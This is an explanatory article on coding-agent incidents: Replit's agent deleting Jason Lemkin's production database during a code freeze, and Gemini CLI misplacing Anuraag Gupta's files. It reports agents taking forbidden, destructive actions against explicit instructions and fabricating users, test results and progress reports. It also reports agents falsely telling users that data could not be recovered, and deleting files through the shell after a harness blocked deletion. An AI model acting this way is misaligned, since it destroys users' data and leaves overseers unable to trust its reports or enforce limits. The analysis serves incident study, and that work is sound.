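# Coding agent incidents where people relied on the agent's mistaken account

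## How coding agents ask for permission and report what they did

A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs commands on a computer or an online service. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The user types a request in ordinary English, such as to fix a failing test or tidy up a folder. The agent reads and edits files, runs programs, and then writes a message about what it did. One request can set off hundreds of commands, so the user depends heavily on that message.

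Two public incidents in July 2025 showed the risk of depending on an agent's *account*, meaning anything it tells the user about what it will do, has done, or can undo. An agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database and then wrongly said that nobody could restore it. Gemini CLI lost a user's files after treating a failed step as done. Each incident combined a damaging command with a false statement, but whether the statement helped cause the damage depends on when the agent made it and what the user had already agreed to.

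### The command loop

The model in a coding agent produces only text, and a separate program called the harness runs the commands. Anthropic's developer page *Bash tool* states that "Claude doesn't run commands itself." The model writes a command, the harness runs it and sends the printed output back as text, and the model then either asks for another command or answers in words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's agent. Every turn there ends with a message to the user, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and the harness includes that message in the text it gives the model on the next turn.

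The model generates its closing message the same way it generates commands, and nothing in the basic loop checks that message against what is on disk. If a command failed and the model missed the failure, the message would read the same as if the command had succeeded.

The model can form a false belief at many points. A belief here means only an assumption behind the model's later commands and messages. Anthropic documents many of these points for Claude Code, mostly while explaining how the harness handles them. If a successful command prints too much, the model receives a preview and the location of the full output, so it may miss a warning further down. Programs signal success or failure with a number called the exit code, but they don't all use it the same way. The harness accounts for the fact that a 1 from the search tool grep can mean "no matches", but it marks a 1 from the related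 tool pgrep as a failure. A command that exceeds its time limit usually moves to the background, still unfinished. If a command exceeds a memory cap set by the user, the operating system kills it, and the result doesn't mention the cap. When an agent hands part of a job to a subagent, a second session of a model, it gets back only a final report, without the commands or output behind it, which puts the agent in much the same position as the user.

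An agent can also lose facts it had earlier in a conversation. When the conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that early instructions may be lost. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that lost instructions of this kind contributed to the misuse in 28.

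The most awkward case is when a command's output is complete and correct but doesn't show whether the task was done properly. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business software and found that it almost always reported success. The paper traces this to the feedback the agent received. A misspelt field name produced an error at once, but a choice that broke company policy produced none. Agents in *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), which had to install the software that research code needs, often inferred from an error-free installation log that everything would run. The remedy is a read-back check, which means looking at the system after a command to confirm that the intended change happened. Without one, an agent can write "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file, as Zhong and colleagues found in one report.

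### When the account comes, and what the user has agreed to

A *proposal* describes an action the agent has not yet taken, and the user may rely on it when approving the action. A *progress report* covers the work done so far, and the user relies on it to decide whether to continue. An *after-the-fact explanation* describes the cause, extent or remedy of harm that somebody has already found. A false proposal can lead the user to approve an action that causes damage. A false explanation comes too late to cause that damage, but it can lead the user to attempt the wrong repair or to believe that no repair exists.

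Coding agents usually propose actions through a permission prompt, a message that shows the action and asks the user to allow it. In Anthropic's example for Claude Code, the prompt contains a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The user can refuse the command or allow it. When allowing it, the user can also choose not to be asked again about commands of this form, or switch to a mode with fewer prompts.

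A plain yes to a permission request is a *specific approval*, which covers one command or one plan. If the user chooses "Don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that also applies in later sessions on the same project. This is *standing permission*, a setting or instruction that lets the agent act without asking each time. Some standing permissions are very broad. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes one setting that lets the agent edit, move and delete files in the working folder without asking, and another that removes nearly all prompts. OpenAI's Codex has one control for what the agent is technically able to do and another for when it must ask, which a user can set to "never".

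Other users were not asked about the action, and no permission they had given covered it. Sometimes the tool's maker had decided that asking was unnecessary. Three of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared let their built-in tools change project files by default. Sometimes the agent got around a block. In several of the reports, a harness blocked deletion through its own file tool, and the agent deleted the files with an ordinary shell command instead.

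The line between specific approval, standing permission and not being asked is not always clear. In Claude Code, a user who accepts a plan can, with the same keypress, put the session into auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. That keypress both approves the plan and gives standing permission for the commands that carry it out. Auto mode has also become the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions, so a user who has never opened the settings may be working under it without having chosen it. That user is closer to not having been asked than to having given standing permission, which a user gives by turning the mode on.

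### An invented example: the old build folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space in a web project. The agent lists the files, finds an entry called `build-old`, and sees that no code refers to it. It proposes to delete the old build folder, which it describes as leftover output from last year. Below that, it shows a command that deletes `build-old/` and everything in it. The user reads both and approves.

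But months ago a colleague replaced the `build-old` folder with a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another location, here the folder where the live site keeps its customers' photographs. Removing only the link would not harm the photographs, but the slash at the end of the path puts them at risk. *[PSA] Working with symbolic links?*, a post on a Linux users' forum, warns that with a trailing slash the delete command can remove the files behind the link and leave the link in place. A reply in a bug report to FreeBSD, another operating system, explains that this happens because the slash makes the system follow the link. Systems differ in what they then allow, and on this one the command deletes the photographs.

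The agent's description agreed with everything it had on record, and the command matched the description. The user's approval was still uninformed, because neither line contained the fact that mattered. Reading the prompt more carefully would not have revealed it, but a file listing that showed where links lead would have. Zhong and colleagues describe this as a general gap, in that prompts show the command but the user needs to know its effects. Their example is a routine build command that reads the user's private key through a malicious component.

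As the hypothetical case continues, the delete command prints nothing, as delete commands do when they succeed, and the agent reports that it has removed the old build folder. The next morning, the site's photographs are gone. The user asks how to get them back, and the agent says that rewinding the session will restore them. Claude Code does have a rewind function, but according to Anthropic, it skips symlinked files and cannot restore remote databases. If the user trusts the agent's answer and lets the nightly backup overwrite the last good copy, that answer has caused further damage.

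### Mistake, confabulation and lie

The proposal in the example was a *mistake*. It followed from the evidence the agent had, but that evidence was incomplete. Misreading complete evidence would also be a mistake. The promise about rewinding was a *confabulation*, a fluent false statement made without knowledge of the facts and without evidence of intent to deceive. The agent had not looked up what a rewind covers. For a false statement to be a *lie*, the truth must have been available to the model and the statement must have served to mislead.

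Among the reports that recorded how the agent reacted to the harm, Zhong and colleagues found that 68% of agents carried on as though nothing had gone wrong, 21% apologised and 11% lied. Their examples of lying are a claim to have fixed all the bugs when none were fixed, fake test results, and made-up recovery steps. People use the word "lied" rather loosely. The fake test results may count as lying, but the recovery steps look more like confabulation, since inventing a wrong remedy doesn't show that the model had the right one available.

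To tell a lie from a mistake or a confabulation, investigators can start with the transcript, the full record of commands and output. They can check whether the contradicting fact reached the model and was still in its context when it wrote the false statement. If not, a lie is hard to establish, and whether the statement was a mistake or a confabulation depends on whether it had any basis in the record. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar test, reserving "overclaim" for a statement that researchers can check against the agent's own tool records, which are already in the model's context.

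An overclaim isn't necessarily a lie, because a model can misread text that it has. Stronger evidence of lying would be written reasoning in which the model notes a failure and decides to hide it, or repeated trials in which the false statement appears only when the truth would count against the agent. Forged proof is also some evidence, since it is hard to produce by accident. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, found success claims backed by fake evidence in 26% of failed runs, and these claims began just when the run could no longer recover. That timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish intent, because a model rewarded in training for work that looked finished might write the same claims at the same point without planning to deceive anyone.

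An agent's confession is weak evidence of why it broke a rule. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent that had ignored a rule said that it becomes absorbed in the problem and leaves out "the step of checking the rules". The agent produced this explanation after the fact, through the same loop as all its others. The transcript can confirm that the agent broke the rule, but not that it did so for the reason it gave.

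An agent's mistake can also be entirely in the command it runs. In July 2026 the developer Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files. Most commonly, the users had given Codex full access and turned off its protections. The model tried to set up a temporary home folder by changing the setting that stores the folder's location, but deleted the user's home folder in what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". Because it already had permission, the agent did not ask before deleting the folder, so the deletion did not depend on whether it described its actions honestly.

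### Two questions for every case

Would a true account have changed the user's decision? And would it have changed the damage?

In the build folder case, a user who knew at the proposal stage where the link led would have refused, and the photographs would still exist. A progress report that said "I have deleted the customers' photographs" would certainly have changed what the user did next. It could have saved the backup, but it could not have undone the deletion. In the home-folder cases, the user made no decision about the command, so the first question is whether an accurate account would have changed the earlier decision to grant full access, given what the user understood then. If nobody asked the user anything, only later accounts could have affected what the user did.

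An accurate account can also fail to change the user's decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. A user in that state who approved an action after reading a false description might have approved it after reading an accurate one too. A false account can also cause damage without a person relying on it, because the agent's message becomes part of the text it works from. For example, an agent that has reported a failed backup as complete may go on to delete the originals.

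Case reports are most useful for establishing the order of events, which they often preserve along with the wording, so a reader can see whether the false statement came before or after the damage. They cannot be used to estimate how often these incidents happen, because people mostly write them when something has gone wrong. Users are also usually guessing in hindsight about what they would have done without the false statement.

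Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports usage records in which users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans, so they evidently treat the two differently. Most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands, though, and the records don't show how many users read them.

Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and 13.6% of them caught it. The result shows how seldom people notice a dangerous command in a test environment, where none of their own files are at risk. The most direct way to find out whether a more accurate description would have helped is to give different people different descriptions of the same command and compare their decisions.

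Tests of models don't include users. *ResearchEnvBench*, for example, compares each agent's report with hidden checks of what actually works. Such tests can measure how often agents give false accounts under known conditions, but nobody approves anything or loses any data, so the tests can't answer either question on their own.

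## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build and host software in a web browser, mostly by telling its coding agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent about nine days building an app there and posting about it on X. After giving him false progress reports for days, the agent deleted the app's database against his instructions. It never asked him to approve the deletion, so the false reports did not mislead him into allowing it. Its later claim that the data could not be recovered did mislead him, though probably for less than a day.

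### From prototype to deletion

Lemkin was "vibe coding", which means describing software in ordinary language and leaving the code to a model. According to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, the agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer* later described the app as a tool meant to match founders with executives from SaaStr's own contacts.

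Lemkin wrote in a blog post of 12 July that he had built a prototype "in just a few hours", as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by day four the agent was overwriting the app on its own to fix bugs, producing fake reports and writing made-up people into the real database. It also built a fake algorithm alongside the real one, so that the app seemed to work. On day seven it admitted to being "lazy and deceptive".

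Lemkin kept using Replit, and in his day-seven post he called it "the most addictive app I've ever used". Three and a half days into the project, Replit had charged him $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he wrote that he wasn't even mad about it.

TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* places day eight on Thursday 17 July. Lemkin complained that the agent "was lying and being deceptive all day". He wrote that it was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and lying about a unit test, an automatic check on one small piece of code. It wrote an apology email at his request, but he said that this also contained lies or half-truths, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He had also declared a code freeze, a ban on changing the code, and the agent kept breaking it.

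His post the next day, which LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces, describes how the day ended. They had rewritten the core pages and made them much better, "And then -- it deleted our production database." He doesn't seem to have been watching, because in another post he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now". According to *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025), Lemkin found out because a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. The agent had also told him, falsely, that its tests had passed.

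The agent then said that Replit's rollback, the function that returns a project to an earlier saved state, did not cover databases, and that it had "destroyed all database versions". Lemkin believed it. Analytics India Magazine quotes him telling his followers, "No ability to rollback". But he tried or obtained a rollback anyway, and it worked. The posts announcing the loss and the recovery both carry the date 18 July. (The Register dates the second one 19 July. Its dates run about a day later than those on the posts, perhaps because of time zones.)

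He resumed work on the app almost at once. Within about two days he wrote that "There is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such tools, and that the agent had broken another freeze seconds after he posted this.

### When the agent invented 4,000 people

The dated evidence suggests that the agent was inventing people before it wiped the database. Gil's account has invented people in the system by day four. Lemkin complained on 17 July that the agent used fake data to cover up bugs, and he did not connect the fake data with a missing database. Many retellings reverse the order and say the agent wiped the database, then invented about 4,000 people to hide the deletion. The Leo's Lightbulbs newsletter *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data* and Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) both put the wipe first.

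The figure of 4,000, which comes from a video Lemkin posted on LinkedIn, is harder to date. Cybernews quotes him saying in the video that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours the week before, that the agent had lied to him all weekend, and that it "finally admitted it lied on purpose". SaaStr (2025) uses nearly the same words in its summary of his appearance on the investment podcast 20VC. 20VC (2025) uploaded that episode at 13:59 UTC on 17 July, early morning in California, and the database disappeared at the end of that day. The LinkedIn video is therefore probably a clip from the episode or something Lemkin recorded around the same time, and in either case the 4,000 people came before the deletion.

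SaaStr's summary of the episode doesn't fit in one detail, because it also mentions a deleted database. The summary is undated, so SaaStr may have written it after the news broke. Lemkin could also have been talking about an earlier, smaller loss, since his 18 July post says the agent "went rogue again". The first explanation seems more likely, and neither explanation places the invented people after the deletion.

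The eleven warnings in capital letters come from the same LinkedIn video, so they probably had little to do with the deletion either. The Register reports Lemkin's remark about them just after mentioning the fictional people. In Cybernews's version, he first says, "I never asked to do this, and it did it on its own." He seems to have meant the invented data or the unrequested changes to his code. SaaStr's own article on the incident later described the warnings as orders not to change code during a freeze, and Leo's Lightbulbs described them as orders not to touch production. Lemkin certainly did forbid changes before the deletion, but it is uncertain how many times.

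The order of events also affects how to interpret the fabrication. If the agent made up the fake people before the deletion, they belong with the false progress reports, since they made an unfinished app look finished. There is then less evidence that the agent tried to hide the deletion than the headlines suggest. The evidence is mainly the false test result and Lemkin's statement that the agent "hid and lied about it".

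### What Lemkin had agreed to

No published record shows Lemkin approving the command that deleted the data, and all the available evidence suggests he didn't. In its own messages, the agent cited a directive reading "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that it also admitted ignoring an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The Stack notes that Lemkin never posted his full prompts or the whole sequence of events, so the unpublished part could contain an approval. But Replit would have had every reason to mention one, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible."

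Lemkin gave Replit's agent something close to standing permission to act when he started using it, because it had no mode in which a user could discuss ideas without risking changes to the app. He later tried to withdraw that permission by telling the agent, but his words reached only the model and changed nothing in the harness. The case therefore clearly belongs with those in which nobody asked the user, because he had explicitly said no.

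According to the agent, the command was `npm run db:push`. A script with that name usually updates a database's structure to match the code, a routine task for developers, and nothing in the name warns of deletion. A user with no freeze in place might well have approved it if the agent had described it as harmless. Lemkin did have a freeze in place and would presumably have refused any command, so whether the data survived depended much more on whether the agent asked him than on how accurately it would have described the command.

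### What rests on the agent's confession

Lemkin got the confession by asking a leading question: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes and repeated the question almost word for word. When he pressed it for reasons, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, it answered 95.

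Part of this has outside support. Masad confirmed on 20 July that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database. His statement is good evidence because his company ran the servers and the admission was embarrassing. The successful rollback shows that the claim about destroyed versions was false.

The agent is the only source for the rest of the account, including its claim that it panicked after database queries came back empty. "Panic" describes a human state, and whether a language model can explain its own actions at all is an open research question. The empty results are at least possible. If the queries did come back empty, either they were faulty or the records were already gone before the command ran. The second possibility would change the story considerably, and only the system's logs could rule it out.

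The record counts are less reliable than they look. The reported figures of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies both come from the agent's confession, which gives the second as "1,196+". The agent couldn't count records it had already deleted, so it must have taken the figures from earlier in the session or made them up. SaaStr's article repeats both figures, including the plus sign, so SaaStr seems to have copied them rather than recounted the records after the recovery. Some of the records may not have described real people, because the agent had been writing fake entries into the same database.

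The agent also said that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been using it for about nine days. He may have spent longer gathering the contacts, but the phrase reads like a stock apology. At about the same time, the agent told him just as confidently that recovery was impossible.

The wording of the confession has changed further in retelling. SaaStr's guide quotes what it calls the "exact message" Lemkin received, but this version opens with "JFC" and an expletive and doesn't match the wording in the earlier reports. "JFC" does appear in Lemkin's own post about the rollback.

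Masad promised a post-mortem "to determine exactly what happened", which could have settled most of these points, but Replit does not appear to have published one. That month it did publish *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a short post about new safety features.

### Whether false progress reports kept him working

Lemkin has said that he "wasted countless hours" because he believed the agent when it told him that features were "working perfectly". This is good evidence that he lost time by relying on the agent's reports, though he was listing lessons from several projects and did not tie the remark to a particular day.

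It is much less clear that the reports kept him on the project. He was already saying "It is lying to me" in the 20VC episode, which was recorded before the deletion. On the day of the deletion, he got up early, excited to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". He also resumed work after the agent had deleted his database and misinformed him about recovering it. He would probably have continued even if the agent had honestly reported a failed unit test.

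Still, the false reports may have fed his enthusiasm. In the same podcast he said he was 80% of the way to a commercial-grade app in less than a week, and some of what he based this on was fake. He also said he was 10% of the way there, so the estimate wasn't very firm. With accurate reports, he might have seen sooner that the matching algorithm was too complex to debug, which he later gave as one reason the project failed. He might then have dropped the design before day eight, though nothing he posted at the time suggests he was close to doing so.

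Nobody seems to have told Lemkin the fact most likely to have changed his behaviour, which was that the preview and live versions of his app used the same database. SaaStr's article says the team never imagined this. In his post about the deletion, Lemkin says his chief technology officer taught him years earlier never to touch the production database. If he had known that every session with the agent touched it, he would probably have moved the data or at least copied it.

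### How close the rollback claim came to making the loss permanent

SaaStr's article says that the false claim "nearly prevented data recovery". Lemkin's public post shows that he believed it. He told Fortune that if he had known what he has since learned about AI tools, he would have challenged the agent and found out that it was wrong, but that otherwise "the same things would have happened". By his reckoning, a true account would have changed what he did after the deletion but would not have prevented the deletion itself.

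For the loss to become permanent, Lemkin would have had to accept it and then either destroy the saved copies, for example by deleting the project, or leave them until they expired. His posts don't show him starting to do either. Replit also had backups, and Masad said he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, 18 July, to offer help. Even if Lemkin had given up, someone who knew about the backups would very likely have told him. Saying that he "nearly" lost the data permanently therefore overstates the danger. A user without a large following, whose posts Masad never saw, would have been at greater risk.

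Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune and Gil say that Lemkin recovered it himself, and the software engineer Vanlightly writes that Lemkin did so against the agent's advice. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about "vibe coding" your way to production* says that Replit first said the data was gone and later discovered that rollback worked. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on the university blog site blogs.ua.es, quotes the opening of a *Fast Company* article based on an interview with Masad, which says that "Replit was able to recover Lemkin's data". It is therefore unclear whether the data was saved because Lemkin doubted what the agent had told him or because Replit's staff helped him.

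The agent's claim about the rollback looks like a confabulation. Masad said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", so it had no good source on what a rollback covered, and it answered anyway. Lemkin called the claim a lie, and SaaStr's article categorizes it as "AI Deception and Hallucination", but nothing published shows that the model had the correct information. The agent's statement that it had destroyed all versions is odder, because it purports to describe the agent's own actions. But that statement also made the agent look worse, which doesn't fit well with a lie told to protect itself.

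The false claim also continued to circulate after the rollback disproved it. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* still says that the agent deleted the data "without warning or rollback".

### The causes and Replit's fixes

The deletion was possible mainly because of the shared database. Replit acknowledged in its announcement, carried by the aggregator PulseAugur, that until then its apps "used a single database for both development and live customer data". Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that, with one database, a change to its structure had to be made only once. In a podcast the following week, which SaaStr summarises, Lemkin called the arrangement "magic when you start". But it also meant that any mistake the agent made while experimenting would affect the live data.

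The second cause was that the freeze existed only as an instruction in the chat. Conventional software teams usually enforce a freeze with some mechanism, such as a server that rejects changes until someone with authority lifts the block, but Replit had no such mechanism to offer Lemkin. The third cause was the agent's lack of documentation, which played no part in the deletion but explains the bad advice afterwards.

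Masad announced repairs on 20 July, and they match the causes fairly well:

| Cause | Replit's fix | What the fix leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Development and live use shared one database | Separate databases, with the agent restricted to the development one by default | Publishing a change to the database's structure can still lose live data |
| The freeze was only an instruction | Plan Mode, in which the agent discusses work but changes nothing | No freeze applies once the user goes back to building |
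| The agent lacked Replit's documentation | A compulsory documentation search before it answers | The agent can still misread what it finds |
| The user didn't know that recovery was possible | One-click restore of code, conversation and database | The user must still learn that the button exists |

The first fix is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Replit introduced it as a trial for new apps and planned to extend it to all users. According to Thom, a conventional program now uses fixed rules to work out changes to the structure of the live database, so the model's judgement isn't involved. However, Replit warns in its current documentation that publishing certain database changes takes careful planning to avoid data loss.

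Plan Mode is weaker. It would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during his freeze without risking the app. In its article, SaaStr doubts that this amounts to a real freeze, which seems right, because a user who wants the agent to work on one page and leave everything else alone still has to rely on the agent to obey.

None of the announced fixes dealt with the invented people, fake reports and false claims of passing tests that Lemkin had complained about for days before the deletion. Separating the databases keeps fake entries out of the live data, but a user can still believe a false report.

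### The dispute over blame

The Stack criticized Lemkin most sharply. Replit's quick-start documentation explained that a rollback discards later edits "as well as any database changes", so a few minutes of reading would have shown that the agent's claim was false. The Stack also wondered whether Lemkin was "gullible" for taking a probabilistic model at its word, and called "production" a grand name for a hastily built pet project. The criticism of the name is fair, since SaaStr's *The brutal truth* concedes that the app still had not shipped, so no working service depended on the data. The same article admits to "blind trust in the AI" and to having no manual backups. The *Fast Company* article is milder. It says that the episode "was not a catastrophic software failure" and warns that vibe coders may misjudge what agents can do.

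The documentation argument holds for the hours after the deletion. Replit had also been publicising its tools for returning to earlier versions. In its changelog of 16 May, two months earlier, Replit (2025) announced checkpoint previews and a "time travel" feature. But the quick-start passage ends by saying that a rollback affects the "entire development environment". A reader who didn't know that there was only one database, and assumed, as Lemkin did, that his live data was stored elsewhere, could reasonably have concluded that a rollback would not affect that data.

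The argument fails as an answer to the deletion itself, because reading about rollback would not have stopped the agent from running the command. Lemkin's complaint was that the platform let an agent reach live data, gave him no means of stopping it and then misinformed him about the result, and Masad accepted most of this. Replit was also selling to people who could not be expected to know better. It called itself "The safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager with "0 coding skills" who had built software on it. Lemkin argued on the podcast that developers catch an agent's false claims with one small test, while business users don't know they need to run one.

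Lemkin's theory of the agent's behaviour deserves less weight. He blamed the model, saying that Claude tries honestly on the first request, begins to cheat on the second and makes things up on the third. This is one frustrated user's impression, and he offered no test of it. An agent without the documentation could also have given the same wrong answer about rollback the first time he asked, so his theory isn't needed to explain that claim.

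## The Gemini CLI file loss of July 2025

On 21 July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files on his Windows computer. At the end of the session, the agent told him it had permanently lost the files. He published an account titled "I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files", and news sites covered the incident alongside the Replit deletion of the week before.

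The files were probably never lost. Gupta later wrote that he had found them in the top folder of his C: drive. The agent's false statement came after the move, so it did not damage the files, but it convinced him that they no longer existed. He then asked AI models what had caused the loss, and they gave a detailed explanation of something that had probably not happened.

### The session, command by command

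Gupta works at Cyware, a cybersecurity firm, and described himself as a "curious PM experimenting with vibe coding", according to Mashable's *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025). He had been trying out Claude Code and wanted to compare it with Gemini CLI, so he started Gemini CLI in a folder called `claude-code-experiments`. He told Mashable that the files there were only experiments.

His request survives in the site frontpage's copy of a Hacker News discussion of his post. He asked the agent to rename its current folder to "AI CLI experiments" and move all the existing files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". He didn't say where this second folder should be. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) calls it a sub-directory, but the agent decided to put it on the desktop, next to the working folder. That location was outside the project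 directory, the folder in which the user starts the tool.

The agent found that it couldn't rename a folder while working inside it, so it proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, a command to create the new folder one level up. The published accounts show no error message at this point.

The agent then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. The loose files disappeared from the project directory, but the subfolders stayed because a wildcard move on Windows moves only files. The agent doesn't seem to have expected that. It then moved the subfolders one at a time and, according to LatestLY, reported afterward that the files had been moved.

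Gupta looked on his desktop and saw no new folder. He asked the agent to undo the move, but its attempts to find and restore the files all failed. The agent then told him, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically."

### What Gupta approved

Neither WinBuzzer's report nor the AI Incident Database entry *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records which commands Gupta confirmed or what he saw when he confirmed them. He probably approved shell commands through Gemini CLI's usual permission prompt. Users have to approve shell commands before they run, and Google's documentation describes a prompt that shows the tool and its arguments. In Google's *Gemini CLI Examples*, a user who wants some photos renamed gets such a prompt and picks "Yes, allow once".

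If Gupta was using the default settings, he saw the `mkdir` and `move` commands and approved each one. He could also have given standing permission earlier in the session and not seen them. Either way, he had asked for the move, unlike Jason Lemkin, who had forbidden changes to his Replit app.

The agent accurately described what Gupta wanted, and the commands matched the description. To refuse them, he would have had to know that the computer would interpret `..\anuraag_xyz project` as a place other than his desktop. He might have noticed this if the prompt had shown the full destination path, starting from the drive letter, provided that the harness resolved the path the same way as the shell that ran the command.

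### The agent's confession

The agent gave its explanation only after the searches had failed. It wrote that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and that its move commands had "sent your files to an unknown location". It added that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project directory. It then wrote, "I have lost your data", and called the failure irreversible.

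The agent was right that the files' location was unknown, but it didn't follow that the files were lost, since files an agent can't see may be safe. The agent had no information about whether the missing files still existed, so its conclusion was a confabulation.

The constraint the agent mentioned was real, but narrower than it claimed. Google's *Gemini CLI file system tools* explains that the built-in tools for listing and reading files work only within the folder where the user launched the program. Shell commands were evidently not confined in the same way, because the agent had just used one to move files out of that folder. No such limit applied to Gupta, who could have searched the whole drive with the Windows search box. In *Another AI fail*, a discussion on a social news site, one reader identified part of the problem, arguing that an agent with a log of its own commands should know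 that the files are wherever it moved them.

The extreme wording may have made the loss seem more certain. But a confession in that style is poor evidence of how much harm the agent has done, because other users in the Hacker News thread reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro apologised like this over trivial failures. One quoted "I am so sorry. I have made another inexcusable error" from a session in which the model was only struggling to make code changes.

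### The diagnosis that spread

The explanation that files were overwritten came from the technical analysis in Gupta's post. The agent never claimed to have overwritten anything. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line, that the analysis had been "written with the help of AI", and that he would like experts to check it.

According to the analysis, the `mkdir` command had "almost certainly failed", so the new folder never existed, and when the destination of a Windows `move` command doesn't exist, Windows renames the file to the destination's name. The asterisk therefore caused Windows to rename each file in turn to `anuraag_xyz project`, each replacing the one before it, so only the last survived.

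The analysis is plausible because it is partly true. Windows and Linux both rename a single file when a user moves it to a name that doesn't exist. The open question is what happens when a user moves several files at once. The analysis cited Microsoft's page on the `move` command, but three Hacker News commenters read the page and found no description of the behaviour. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from what people reported about the command itself.

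### Three files and one missing folder

Suppose the agent runs the same wildcard move when the project directory contains `notes.txt`, `app.py` and `logo.png`, and the desktop has no folder called `anuraag_xyz project`.

If Gupta's analysis is right, Windows first turns `notes.txt` into a file on the desktop called `anuraag_xyz project`, with no extension. Then `app.py` takes the same name and replaces it, and `logo.png` replaces that. The user is left with one oddly named file, which is really the logo. (The post placed this leftover file in the original folder, but a commenter pointed out that the two dots would put it one level up.)

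Two commenters, layer8 and Ukv, objected that Windows won't do this. They wrote that it stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", which would leave all three files where they were. Another commenter, llm_nerd, claimed that a wildcard move creates the missing folder and puts the files in it. The first account is better supported, since layer8 and Ukv both gave the exact wording of the error and llm_nerd posted no output. No files would be lost under either account.

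Overwriting could still happen if the agent moved the files with three separate commands. The first would create the misnamed file, and the second would try to replace it. Windows normally asks before replacing a file, and a commenter called fireattack posted the Yes/No/All prompt. According to layer8, however, it doesn't ask when the command runs from a batch file (a script of saved commands), and an agent's harness might run commands that way. So the overwriting described in the analysis is possible on Windows, but not with the command quoted in Gupta's post.

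The session itself provides another test, because each theory predicts where the files should have ended up.

| What happened to the move | Where the three files would be | Does the session fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Each file overwrote the last | One file left, named `anuraag_xyz project` | No. A commenter who checked the output found no such file |
| Windows stopped with an error | All three still in the project directory | No. The files had gone |
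| Windows created the missing folder | All three in a new folder on the desktop | No. Gupta looked and found no folder |
| The folder already existed somewhere else | All three in that other place | Yes |

The files left the project directory, so the `move` command must have had somewhere to put them. That suggests that `mkdir` had worked after all, but had created the folder in the wrong place. Ukv reached this conclusion from the published commands alone. Another commenter, daxfohl, wrote that the files "have to be somewhere", suggested the root folder, and advised Gupta to keep looking.

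### The files in the root folder

Gupta later wrote in a reply to his own bug report on GitHub, "I did find these files in the C:\ root upon a deeper search." He apologised for raising the alarm and thanked a user called amensel for flagging the matter. He explained that he had stopped looking because the agent's responses, and then the "analysis" by Gemini and Claude, had sent him "down a bad rabbit hole". A user called suttontom quotes the reply in the last comment in frontpage's copy of the thread.

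The evidence for this correction is second-hand, and suttontom was plainly annoyed with Gupta. Still, the comment gives the reply at some length and links to the bug report, where anyone could check it. Gupta had no obvious reason to invent an admission that embarrassed him. His admission also fits how the commands behave, unlike the published diagnosis. The files were very likely on his computer the whole time.

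Nobody has explained publicly why the files went to C:\. The shell can't have been running in the wrong folder, because the asterisk matched the right files. Only the destination was wrong, and that was the part of the command in quotation marks. Gemini CLI may have inserted a backslash before the opening quotation mark when it passed the command to Windows. Windows treats a path that begins with a backslash as starting from the top of the drive. There is no folder above that, so the two dots would have no effect, and `mkdir` would create the folder directly under C:\. The `move` command would then follow the same wrong path to that folder.

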